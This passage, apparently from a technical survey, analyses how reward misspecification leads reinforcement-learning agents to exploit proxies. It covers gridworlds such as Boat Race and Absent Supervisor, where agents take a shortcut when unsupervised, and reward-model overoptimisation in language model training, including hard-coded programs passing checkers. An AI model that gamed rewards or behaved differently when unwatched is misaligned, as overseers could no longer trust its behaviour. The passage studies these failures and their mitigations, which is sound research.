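Off-policy learning corrects only one kind of error in the reward, the loss of reward caused by overriding the agent. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is otherwise correct. Rainbow still learned the exploits in Boat Race, Absent Supervisor and the box-pushing and tomato worlds. Ignoring overrides can also be a mistake. In another gridworld, the agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50 points. After it drinks, 90% of its moves are random. Q-learning values the state after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight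 to the gold, so Rainbow drinks. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update learned to avoid the whisky.

### Shortening the horizon

Setting the discount γ to 0 also limits credit to one step, so MONA is the extreme case of a short horizon with approval added. Less drastic discounting can remove a slow exploit too, but it favours a quick one. Suppose honest work earns 10 points after 10 steps, a slow exploit earns 15 after 20 steps and a quick exploit earns 6 after 2 steps. Their discounted returns are:

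| Discount γ | Honest work | Slow exploit | Quick exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 15.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.95 | 5.99 | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| 0.90 | 3.49 | 1.82 | 4.86 |

Honest work beats the slow exploit when 10γ¹⁰ > 15γ²⁰ (γ below about 0.960) and the quick one when 10γ¹⁰ > 6γ² (γ above about 0.938), so only the narrow range between these values gives the intended result. A hard cutoff, which counts rewards in full up to a set number of steps ahead and ignores the rest, is easier to set here because any cutoff from 10 to 19 steps favours honest work.

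Farquhar and colleagues found a similar range in Camera Dropbox when they varied the cutoff. With noisy approval, agents with very short horizons often failed at the task, those with somewhat longer horizons did what the designers intended, and those with long horizons blocked the camera. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera took more boxes. A designer who doesn't know how long the shortest exploit takes can't tell where the safe range ends.

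A longer horizon does not always raise the return. In a small constructed decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead gets the maximum return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. An agent with a short horizon can also carry out a long exploit by chance, if the steps that set it up happen to earn a high reward immediately.

Shortening the horizon can even make a working penalty ineffective. In the Absent Supervisor environment, a supervised agent with no discount earns 41 points by taking the detour and 17 by taking the shortcut across the punishment tile. With γ = 0.8, the detour is worth 4.1 and the shortcut 5.6, because the 50 points at the end of the detour arrive six steps later. The agent would then do best to take the shortcut even when the supervisor is present.

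## Exploration bonuses and optimism

Training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent has tried. Random actions add some variety, but they rarely produce the long sequence of correct actions that a hard task requires. An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching anything new, uncertain or surprising. The agent then maximises R + βB, where B is the bonus and β is its weight. The algorithm computes B from the agent's experience, without access to R*.

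### A bandit with one misspecified payoff

A bandit, with its single state and several arms, shows the principle most simply. An upper-confidence-bound learner always pulls the arm with the highest index:

index = average payoff so far + c √(ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of pulls, n is the number of pulls of this arm, and c sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is largest for arms the learner has rarely tried, so the learner treats each arm as about as good as the evidence allows. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. Pulling an overrated arm lowers its index, which corrects the overestimate. With a suitable c, the number of times the learner pulls a poor arm grows only with the logarithm of t.

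Now take two arms with the payoffs from an unsupervised episode of Absent Supervisor. The shortcut has a proxy payoff of 47 and a true payoff of 17, and the detour pays 41 on both measures. With c = 10 and no noise, the learner behaves as follows:

| Total pulls | Pulls of the detour | Average proxy payoff | Average true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 7 | 46.6 | 18.7 |
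| 1,000 | 15 | 46.9 | 17.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 38 | 47.0 | 17.0 |

The bonus keeps sending the learner back to the detour, where it observes 41 and returns to the shortcut. If the payoffs varied with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the detour's average would shrink from about 3.8 after 7 pulls to 1.6 after 38. More exploration would only make the learner surer that the shortcut has the higher payoff. Doubling c raises detour pulls in the first thousand from 15 to 47 and the average true payoff from 17.4 to 18.1, but this small benefit comes entirely from pulling the arm the learner rates lower, and it fades with time.

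Exploration can also undo a lucky mistake. With noisy payoffs, a learner without a bonus might draw 35 on its first try of the shortcut and 41 from the detour, and never try the shortcut again. Each later pull would then have a search error of 6 but a search cost of −24. The confidence-bound learner would try the shortcut again, learn that it averages 47, and switch to it, losing 24 points of true payoff per pull.

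### Counts, curiosity and random networks

In an environment with many states, the bonus has to lead the agent through a sequence of actions. An early method for small environments added a bonus of β/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. This bonus shrinks at the same rate as uncertainty about the action's effects, so after 100 visits it is a tenth of what it was after one.

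Plain counts fail in video games because almost every screen is unique. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. They trained a model to assign a probability to each screen. Let ρ be a screen's probability before the model sees it once more, and ρ′ its probability afterwards. If these behaved like ordinary frequencies, N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), then

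N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises its probability from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. If the probability rises only to 2.1%, the screen is much more familiar and the pseudo-count is about 20.

Their main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must cross many rooms full of traps to find a few rewards. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, an agent with the new bonus learned to pass consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

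Curiosity methods reward surprise instead. The agent learns to predict the next observation from the current one and its action, and the bonus is the squared prediction error:

B = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖²

The error should fall as the agent becomes familiar with a part of the environment, which leaves unfamiliar parts more attractive.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent predicts. Random network distillation (RND) starts with a neural network f whose parameters are random and never change. A second network, f̂, learns to copy its output on the states that the agent visits. The bonus is

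B(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The copy is inaccurate on states unlike those it was trained on, so its error measures novelty. On Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. Even agents that never received the game score consistently found more than half the rooms, because the keys and doors that give points also lead to new places.

### When the bonus is wrong

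The designer wants experience that teaches the agent something useful. The bonus is only a proxy for this, so it can itself be misspecified. The standard example is the noisy television, a thought experiment in which an agent that receives a bonus for prediction error finds a screen of random static. The agent can never learn to predict the next image, so it keeps receiving the bonus for watching.

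A coin has the same effect. If the agent codes heads as 1 and tails as 0, its best prediction is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the coin forever is worth 0.25 / 0.01 = 25. An agent that could instead collect a single task reward of 10 and end the episode does better to keep watching the coin.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, real randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a failure of training. Only a lack of data indicates novelty. RND removes randomness and lack of capacity as causes, because f always gives the same output for the same state and f̂ can in principle copy f exactly. The error on both heads and tails therefore falls towards zero.

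An RND bonus can still distract an agent from its task when randomness keeps producing new states. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong et al., 2022) tests this in a small world with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Dots appear along the corridor in new positions each episode, which kept the bonus from fading during training. The agent with the bonus collected less task reward than one without it. Researchers call a similar fault in Montezuma's Revenge "dancing with skulls". Near misses with enemies are rare and varied, so the bonus encourages the agent to take risks.

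In October 2026, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett made the criticism precise in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* They imagined a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. Play mode keeps the display producing random digits and colours without revealing whether the alarm will ring. The agent observes the alarm in both modes.

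The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so play teaches it nothing extra. An agent that inspects can use its own record to simulate everything a playing agent would have observed. The reverse is impossible, because no finite period of silence rules out a later alarm. Yet an agent that maximises a count bonus over 64 or more steps skips inspection, because the display keeps producing a greater variety of symbols. Prediction-error rewards also favour play, as does empowerment, which rewards the ability to influence future observations.

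A reward for information gain, which measures how much the agent's beliefs about the possible worlds change, favours inspection over any finite period. The choice of measure also matters. In another example, the agent can learn four random bits at once or only three of them one at a time. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, it is 1.875 for learning all four bits and 3 for learning three, so it favours learning less. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 bits for the second, so it ranks them correctly.

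Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain rewards every strict improvement in exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each some probability. This condition is hard to meet outside small examples. Their results are also about policies that maximise a bonus exactly, whereas an agent in training may try inspection several times before it settles on play, and may learn from those attempts.

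### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that persist

A bonus based on the agent's whole training history normally fades as the environment becomes familiar, so the agent's objective returns to R. Other bonuses, such as one for the first visit to each location, reset every episode and so remain a permanent part of the objective.

Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two in a game where the agent crosses six rooms with lava for walls and gets a reward only at the goal. They varied the number of maps and averaged the reward over five runs:

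| Number of maps | Bonus over all training | Bonus within each episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

A bonus based on counts over all training fails with many maps because a location familiar from one map may be worth visiting in another. But on a single map with several dead-end corridors, it scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus scored 0.10. The agent receives the same episodic bonus for every corridor each time, so it has no reason to move on to the next one. Performance also depends on which features the bonus counts. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead of locations, the bonus over all training scored 0.99 with unlimited maps.

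When the reward is misspecified, a persistent exploration bonus can change which policies are best, for better or worse. In Boat Race, sailing laps and exploiting the proxy by stepping back and forth earn the same proxy return. A small bonus for the first visit to each cell in an episode would break the tie, since a lap visits eight cells and stepping back and forth visits two. But the bonus would stop after one lap, so a boat that sailed a single lap and then stepped back and forth would collect as much as one that raced for all 100 steps, with a true return of 8 instead of 100. If the bonus faded over training, the original tie would eventually return.

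### Repairs that keep the best policies

Researchers have tried to get the benefit of a bonus without letting it change the final policy. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the theorem about potentials to exploration. The agent receives the bonus as usual but loses the whole sum at the last step of the episode, so the best policies stay the same. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes (2024) found that this method kept agents from settling on a poor policy in two small gridworlds and could speed up training.

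The method works badly in long episodes. Canceling a discounted bonus total of U on step N requires a final penalty of U / γᴺ⁻¹. With a discount of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a total of 1 requires a penalty of about 23,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained this way on Montezuma's Revenge never scored a point. Taking each bonus back one step later avoided the huge penalty, but the agents still did worse than with plain RND. Reducing the bonus steadily to zero by the middle of training worked at first, but performance fell as the bonus neared zero and never recovered.

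Forbes and colleagues therefore proposed a method that adjusts the bonus only where it would reverse a judgement based on the task reward. The learner estimates the future task reward and the future bonus separately. If an action is worse than the policy's average on the task but the bonus would make it look better, the method lowers the bonus. It makes the opposite correction for an action that is at least as good as average. The best version, which phased in the correction during training, did better than plain RND over 20 runs (p = 0.038). The proof assumes accurate value estimates, which are hardest to get early in training.

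Chen and colleagues took a different approach with Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). It maximises the task reward plus the bonus, subject to the condition

J_R(π) = max J_R

so that the policy must earn as much task reward as any policy can. Since the maximum is unknown, EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone for comparison. When the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the second policy, EIPO puts more weight on the task reward. When it earns more, the bonus gains influence.

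Across 61 Atari games, a run with plain RND had a 49% chance of outscoring a run without any bonus, while a run with EIPO and RND had a 65% chance. EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating a version whose bonus followed a fixed schedule, partly because some games needed more exploration late in training.

These repairs protect the ranking under R. In the bandit above, EIPO's condition would require an average payoff of 47, so the agent would have to take the shortcut every time. If a bonus happened to favour the detour by 10 points, EIPO would suppress it. A designer who is sure of the task reward wants this, but when the reward is misspecified, suppressing the bonus removes an influence that could have helped.

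### Optimistic bonuses in preference training

Many language models learn from human comparisons. People choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to score the chosen response higher. The language model then trains on these scores, usually with a KL penalty. In the online version, the updated model repeatedly writes new pairs for people to compare. A response that the model almost never writes will rarely, if ever, appear in a comparison, even if it is good. Some designers prompt the model to explore or add bonuses for random choices, but neither method directs the model towards gaps in the comparisons.

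Several methods tried to add optimism by training the reward model both to fit the comparisons and to maximise the best achievable return. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that with the usual KL penalty this has no effect on the policy. The extra term only raises all the scores for a prompt by the same amount, and both the comparisons and the best policy depend only on differences between scores. With some other penalties, the term pulls the policy towards what the reference policy already writes. The implemented versions of these methods did better, but only because they used approximations that departed from the theory.

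The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) corrects this by rewarding the policy for lowering the probability of responses that the reference policy commonly produces. That leaves more probability for rare ones. The simplest version is −π(y | x), averaged over responses y that the reference policy writes to prompt x. Li and colleagues tested three versions against the same training without a bonus, using a KL penalty throughout:

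| Test | No bonus | GEB, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate over starting model, Mistral | 78.4% | 79.7–81.0% |
| Win rate over starting model, Llama 3 8B | 73.1% | 74.3–75.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, Llama 3 8B | 25.7 | 24.9–28.3 |
| Three mathematics tests, 16 attempts, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 61.9–62.8% |

The gains in the first three rows are small. The preference labels came from another reward model, not people, so those experiments show only that the bonus helps a policy score better under a learned judge. The mathematics result is stronger evidence for exploration because it used only problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts, and a checker determined whether the answers were right.

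Li and colleagues applied the bonus only to the rejected response in each pair, so that it would not lower the probability of preferred responses. They also kept the bonus small. Results were stable when it was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main training loss, but a larger bonus interfered with learning from the preferences.

GEB treats rarity under the reference policy as a sign of uncertainty, so it doesn't have to estimate uncertainty directly. But odd text that a reward model overrates is also rare under the reference policy, so the bonus cannot distinguish it from an excellent answer that the policy seldom produces.

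### Rewarding different solutions

DIVER (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*) rewards a language model for solving a problem in several ways. It adds a score to GRPO for how much each response differs from the others in its group. One version of the score compares wording, and the other measures the share of a response's formulas that appear nowhere else in the group.

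With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a combination of the two averaged 43.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% for a version of GRPO that encouraged exploration through looser clipping. On three tests outside mathematics, the combination averaged 58.8% and the GRPO version 55.2%. The advantage was larger when the model had many attempts. DIVER solved 50.0% of the 2025 AIME problems in at least one of 32 attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than a method that kept the model's word choices random.

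As safeguards, Hu and colleagues capped the diversity reward, reduced its weight during training and gave it only to correct answers. When they gave it to all answers or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long, because long responses offer more ways to differ, and test scores fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy.

They also describe the reward as potential-based and prove that it leaves the best policies unchanged, but the proof does not seem to apply to the reward they used. Summing that reward over the steps of a response leaves the diversity of the finished response, whereas the theorem requires the final potential to be zero. The diversity reward is therefore an ordinary bonus. Suppose one method solves a problem 60% of the time with a diversity score of 0.2, and another solves it 55% of the time with a score of 0.9. If the diversity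 weight is 0.2 and only correct answers earn the bonus, their average rewards are 0.6 × 1.04 = 0.624 and 0.55 × 1.18 = 0.649, so training favours the less accurate method.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify even a tiny diversity reward. If all four responses in a group are correct, plain GRPO makes no update. Adding diversity rewards of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05 changes the advantages to −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, the same as for three failures and one pass. Making all four diversity rewards ten times smaller would leave these advantages unchanged, so reducing the diversity weight gives little protection in such groups until it reaches zero.

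Restricting the reward to correct answers also relies on the checker, because a hard-coded program that passes earns extra reward for differing from the other programs in its group.

### Optimism and pessimism about a learned reward

A learned reward model's scores do not reveal its mistakes, however often the language model produces an overrated response, whereas the payoffs of an ordinary bandit would show that an action was overrated. Correcting the reward model requires new labels from people or from another source closer to the true reward.

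Suppose a reward model gives a familiar kind of response a score of 6, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and an unusual kind a score of 5, with an uncertainty of 2. An optimistic policy adds the uncertainty to each score, getting 6.5 and 7, and chooses the unusual response. A pessimistic policy subtracts it, getting 5.5 and 3, and chooses the familiar one. If the unusual response is really worth 3, the optimistic policy has chosen the worse response. New labels would reveal this after a few tries, but without them the policy would keep writing bad responses. If the unusual response is really worth 7, the pessimistic policy loses a point on every response and may never find out.

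Even without a bonus, optimising a learned reward favours responses whose scores are too high. Among 100 responses of equal quality whose scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top score will be about 2.5 too high on average. Optimism adds to this effect because it gives the largest bonus where the errors are likely to be largest.

The case for optimism is strongest when labels keep arriving. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, without directed exploration, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. Their gains on difficult mathematics problems also support this, since a checker corrected any misplaced optimism. Pessimism suits training on a fixed set of labels. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and used either their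 lowest score or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. A much larger reward model served as the true reward. When the system picked the highest-scoring of many responses, these cautious scores almost eliminated the decline in true reward from over-optimisation. In PPO training they reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

A designer can use optimism to choose which responses to send for labelling and pessimism to choose which policy to deploy. But pessimism only helps if the reward model is uncertain where it is wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that groups of reward models sometimes shared the same errors, which the language model could still exploit. The bandit at the start of this section is the extreme case. After 500 pulls of each arm, a pessimist with c = 10 would subtract about 1.2 from both averages, leaving 45.8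 and 39.8, and would choose the shortcut.

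## Entropy regularisation and KL penalties

Entropy regularisation rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, whereas an exploration bonus rewards it for reaching something new. A KL penalty lowers the agent's reward as its policy moves away from a reference policy. Both entropy regularisation and a KL penalty stop training from putting all the probability on the option with the highest proxy reward, which leaves some for an option that the proxy underrates.

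### The maximum-entropy policy for a single choice

A policy's entropy in a state is H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a), where log is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum, log n, if n actions are equally likely. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises

E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(· | sₜ)) ]

where the coefficient α sets how much a unit of entropy is worth in reward.

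For a single choice, the best policy follows from one condition. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the objective, so its derivative, R(a) − α log π(a) − α, must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

π(a) = exp(R(a)/α) / Σ_b exp(R(b)/α)

In an unsupervised episode of Absent Supervisor, the shortcut has a proxy payoff of 47 and the detour 41. The detour's share is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(6/α)), which is 0.25% at α = 1 and 27% at α = 6. It approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it, because the shortcut has the higher proxy payoff. The true payoffs, 17 and 41, do not appear in the formula, so the detour would get the same share even if it were the worse option.

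A larger α also gives more probability to options that are bad on both measures. Suppose that the agent can also wander until the episode ends, which scores −100 under both rewards:

| α | Shortcut | Detour | Wandering | Average proxy return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0% | 47.0 | 17.1 |
| 6 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% | 45.4 | 23.5 |
| 25 | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.2% | 44.1 | 27.4 |
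| 100 | 46.0% | 43.4% | 10.6% | 28.8 | 15.0 |

The true return peaks at about 27, two thirds of what an agent would earn by always taking the detour. A designer who sees only the proxy return cannot find this peak, because the proxy return falls steadily as α rises.

The limit of one half applies only when there are two options. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) explains that, over a whole run in a deterministic environment, the probability of each sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A behaviour that the agent can carry out in many ways therefore gets more total probability. Three different detours worth 41 each would together get 52% at α = 6. An exploit with many variants also gets more total probability.

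Entropy helps more when the proxy ranks two behaviours equally. In Boat Race, a boat on an arrow tile can move forward to the next corner or back to the previous one, and both moves lead to the same future proxy reward. The maximum-entropy policy therefore chooses each with equal probability. With a small α, it makes about 50 net clockwise moves in 100 steps, compared with 0 for the exploit and 100 for a boat that sails laps.

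Entropy regularisation can also reduce the number of episodes the agent needs. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of episodes needed to solve an entropy-regularised problem to within an error ε can grow in proportion to 1/ε, instead of 1/ε² without the entropy term. Halving the permitted error then doubles the number of episodes rather than quadrupling it. The entropy term also introduces a bias, because the regularised problem has a slightly different best policy. The faster rate reduces search error, which brings the agent closer to the behaviour that maximises the proxy reward.

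### The case for randomness under an uncertain reward

Random behaviour can be the best response to uncertainty about the goal. Eysenbach and Levine imagine a cookie hidden in one of two jars. An agent that always looks in the left jar will search forever if the cookie is in the other. Let p be the probability that a given jar holds the cookie, and let π be the probability that the agent tries that jar on each attempt. The expected number of attempts is the sum of p/π over the jars, and the policy that minimises it makes π proportional to √p. If the left jar has an 80% chance of holding the cookie, the agent should try it two thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 attempts on average, compared with 2 if it tries that jar 80% of the time.

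This is also the maximum-entropy policy for the reward ½ log p with α = 1. The result depends on a reward that encodes the designer's uncertainty and on the search ending when the agent reaches the true goal. In Absent Supervisor, however, the proxy reward is 6 points higher for the shortcut, and the agent receives no signal when it does what the designer wanted.

A more general defence treats the proxy as approximately right and asks how badly a policy could do if someone changed it. Eysenbach and Levine prove that, for α = 1, the maximum-entropy objective of any policy equals its worst expected return over the set of rewards

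r′(s, a) = R(s, a) − log q(a | s)

where q can be any policy. An imagined opponent looks at the agent's policy and picks q. On average, the opponent's change adds −Σₐ π(a) log q(a) to the reward, and this is smallest when q = π, where it equals the entropy. Maximising reward plus entropy is therefore the same as maximising the worst case over this set.

A probability is never above 1, so −log q is never negative, and no reward in the set is lower than the proxy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues point out in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) that the policy is then robust only to increases in reward. But most misspecified rewards in the gridworlds omit a penalty, so the true reward is lower than the proxy wherever that penalty applies.

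Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, use a set that allows limited decreases. For one choice, a changed reward r̃ belongs to it if

log Σₐ exp(R(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε

The worst case equals the maximum-entropy objective only when ε = 0, although the theorem states the equality for some positive ε. Setting ε = 0 again rules out decreases. With a positive ε, the opponent can subtract ε from every reward, which lowers the worst case by ε. The same policy is still best against this opponent, but its guaranteed return shrinks as the set grows.

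Brekelmans and colleagues replace entropy with a KL penalty towards a reference policy π₀. With Δ(a) as the amount by which the opponent lowers the proxy reward for action a, the permitted changes are those with

Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1

For every reward in this set, the policy's expected return is at least its expected proxy return minus α times its KL divergence from π₀. With a uniform π₀, the best policy is still the maximum-entropy one, but the opponent can now lower some rewards if it raises others. The worst change lowers the reward for action a by α log(π(a)/π₀(a)), so it reduces the reward for actions the policy takes more often than π₀ does.

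### Testing the gridworld errors against the guarantee

In an unsupervised episode of Absent Supervisor, the proxy overrates the shortcut by 30 points and gets the detour right. The condition becomes

π₀(shortcut) × exp(30/α) + π₀(detour) ≤ 1

The two reference probabilities add up to 1 and the exponential is greater than 1, so unless the reference never takes the shortcut, the left-hand side is too large for every α and the error lies outside the set. The same is true of the error in the box-pushing world, where the proxy overrates the corner route by 10 points and scores the sideways push correctly, and of any reward that leaves out a penalty and makes no error in the other direction.

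Boat Race is different because its proxy is 50 points too high for the exploit and 50 too low for laps. If we treat each behaviour as one option, a uniform reference still leaves this error outside the set. A reference that sails laps 90% of the time brings the error inside if α is at least 22.8. The two behaviours have the same proxy return, so the best regularised policy is the reference itself. It is guaranteed a true return of 50 and actually gets 90.

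The guarantee can be extended to cover the shortcut too. Adding the same constant to every true payoff does not change which option is better, and a large enough constant moves the true reward into the set. Subtracting the constant afterwards gives a weaker guarantee about the original payoffs. With α = 6 and a uniform reference, the policy is guaranteed a true return of at least 18.8 and gets 23.5, compared with 17 for always taking the shortcut. With a reference that takes the detour 90% of the time, the guarantee rises to 25.4 and the actual return to 35.4. The extended set also includes the opposite of the real error, in which the proxy overrates the detour by 30 points. The policy hedges against both errors and leans towards the option with the higher proxy reward.

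Eysenbach and Levine scored policies on four simulated control tasks under the worst reward in the theorem's set, R − log π. Maximum-entropy training did well and standard training did not, which supports the theorem for the rewards it covers. In another task, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and they added a barrier after training. The standard policy always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often went round it. The reward for reaching the goal was correct throughout, so this experiment tests robustness to a change in the environment rather than to a misspecified reward.

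### Entropy collapse in language models

Language models tend to lose entropy during reinforcement learning, even when this is unwanted. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with more severe entropy collapse are also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence is a poorer guide to their accuracy.

For a small update of size η, the change in entropy at one position in the text is approximately

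ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a | s), A(s, a))

as *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) derives for an update called the natural policy gradient. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives a version for the ordinary policy gradient, where each token's advantage is multiplied by its probability. Entropy falls when the tokens that the model already favours are also the ones with high advantages. Suppose that a model chooses token X 80% of the time and token Y 20% of the time. If only X leads to a pass, the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8, the covariance is 0.22 and entropy falls. If only Y leads to a pass, the covariance is −0.22 and entropy rises until Y is as likely as X, then falls.

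*ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, goes further, stating that this kind of training cannot raise entropy without an explicit bonus. The example with token Y shows that it can, at least for a while. It also shows that rising entropy is no sign of healthy exploration, since Y could be the first step of an exploit the model has just discovered. *ENVS* is right that entropy losses compound, because each update samples from a policy that the previous update has already narrowed.

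Cui and colleagues (2025) found that performance in such runs follows the law performance = c − k exp(H), where H is entropy and the constants c and k differ between runs. Performance therefore rises as entropy falls, and the gains stop when entropy reaches zero. If c is 0.8 and k is 0.1, performance is 0.53 at an entropy of 1 and 0.70 at an entropy of zero.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a more general law from a model in which training shifts probability between whole strategies. In this model, the logarithm of the remaining shortfall in reward is linear in entropy, and the slope depends on how the strategies are distributed near the best one. A slope of 1 gives Cui and colleagues' law. In simulations with predicted slopes of 2, 1 and 0.5, the fitted slopes were 2.006, 0.986 and 0.487.

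The law concerns entropy over strategies, which can change differently from entropy over tokens. In one of the paper's examples, strategy entropy fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27. The model was settling on fewer approaches but wording them in more varied ways. A plain entropy bonus often works poorly in language models partly because it is normally computed from token probabilities, so the model can collect it by varying its phrasing.

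A large vocabulary also makes the entropy coefficient α hard to set. Suppose that one token is right at some position and 100,000 others are wrong, each worth G less in expected reward. By the formula for a single choice, the wrong tokens together get 0.1% of the probability when α is G/18.4, but half of it when α is G/11.5. A 60% increase in α is therefore enough to take the bonus from negligible to ruining the text. Since G differs from one position to the next, no single coefficient suits a whole response.

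Newer methods are more selective. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when the model checks its own work. It adds a capped entropy term to the advantage and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. Training then gives extra credit to what the model wrote at uncertain points, without directly pushing the model towards randomness. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) proves that raising the sampling temperature during a collapse adds an entropy-increasing component to the update.

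These methods keep more kinds of response in the training data, but training still reinforces the ones the checker rewards. In the gridworld study described in the next section, changing the entropy coefficient did not remove the exploits either.

### Staying close to a reference policy

The KL divergence of a policy π from a reference π₀ is Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If training maximises R minus α times this divergence, the best policy for a single choice is

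π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(R(a)/α)

When the shortcut and the detour are the only options, the trained policy never takes the detour more often than the reference policy does. If the reference policy takes the detour 90% of the time, the trained policy takes it 77% of the time at α = 6 and 2% at α = 1. It takes the shortcut more often than the detour when α is below 2.7. If the reference policy takes the detour only 10% of the time, the trained policy takes it 4% of the time at α = 6.

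With more options, the detour's share can rise while that of a worse option falls. If the reference wanders 90% of the time and takes the detour and the shortcut 5% of the time each, the policy at α = 6 would take the detour 27% of the time and the shortcut 73%.

For language models, the standard measurements of what happens as a policy moves away from its reference come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the 100,000 response pairs it labelled. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

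The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

- Picking the best of n responses: d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning with PPO: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

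Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties of different sizes with PPO. A penalty raised the proxy score that the policy could reach at a given distance, but it did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Coste and colleagues, however, found a small penalty useful when combined with cautious scores from the reward-model ensembles described in the previous section.

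They also caution against using KL divergence to compare methods. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, and a small, well-aimed change to the policy can alter its behaviour greatly while barely increasing the divergence.

### How far the labels can support optimisation

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

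σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. The proof assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise the limit, and only more labels can.

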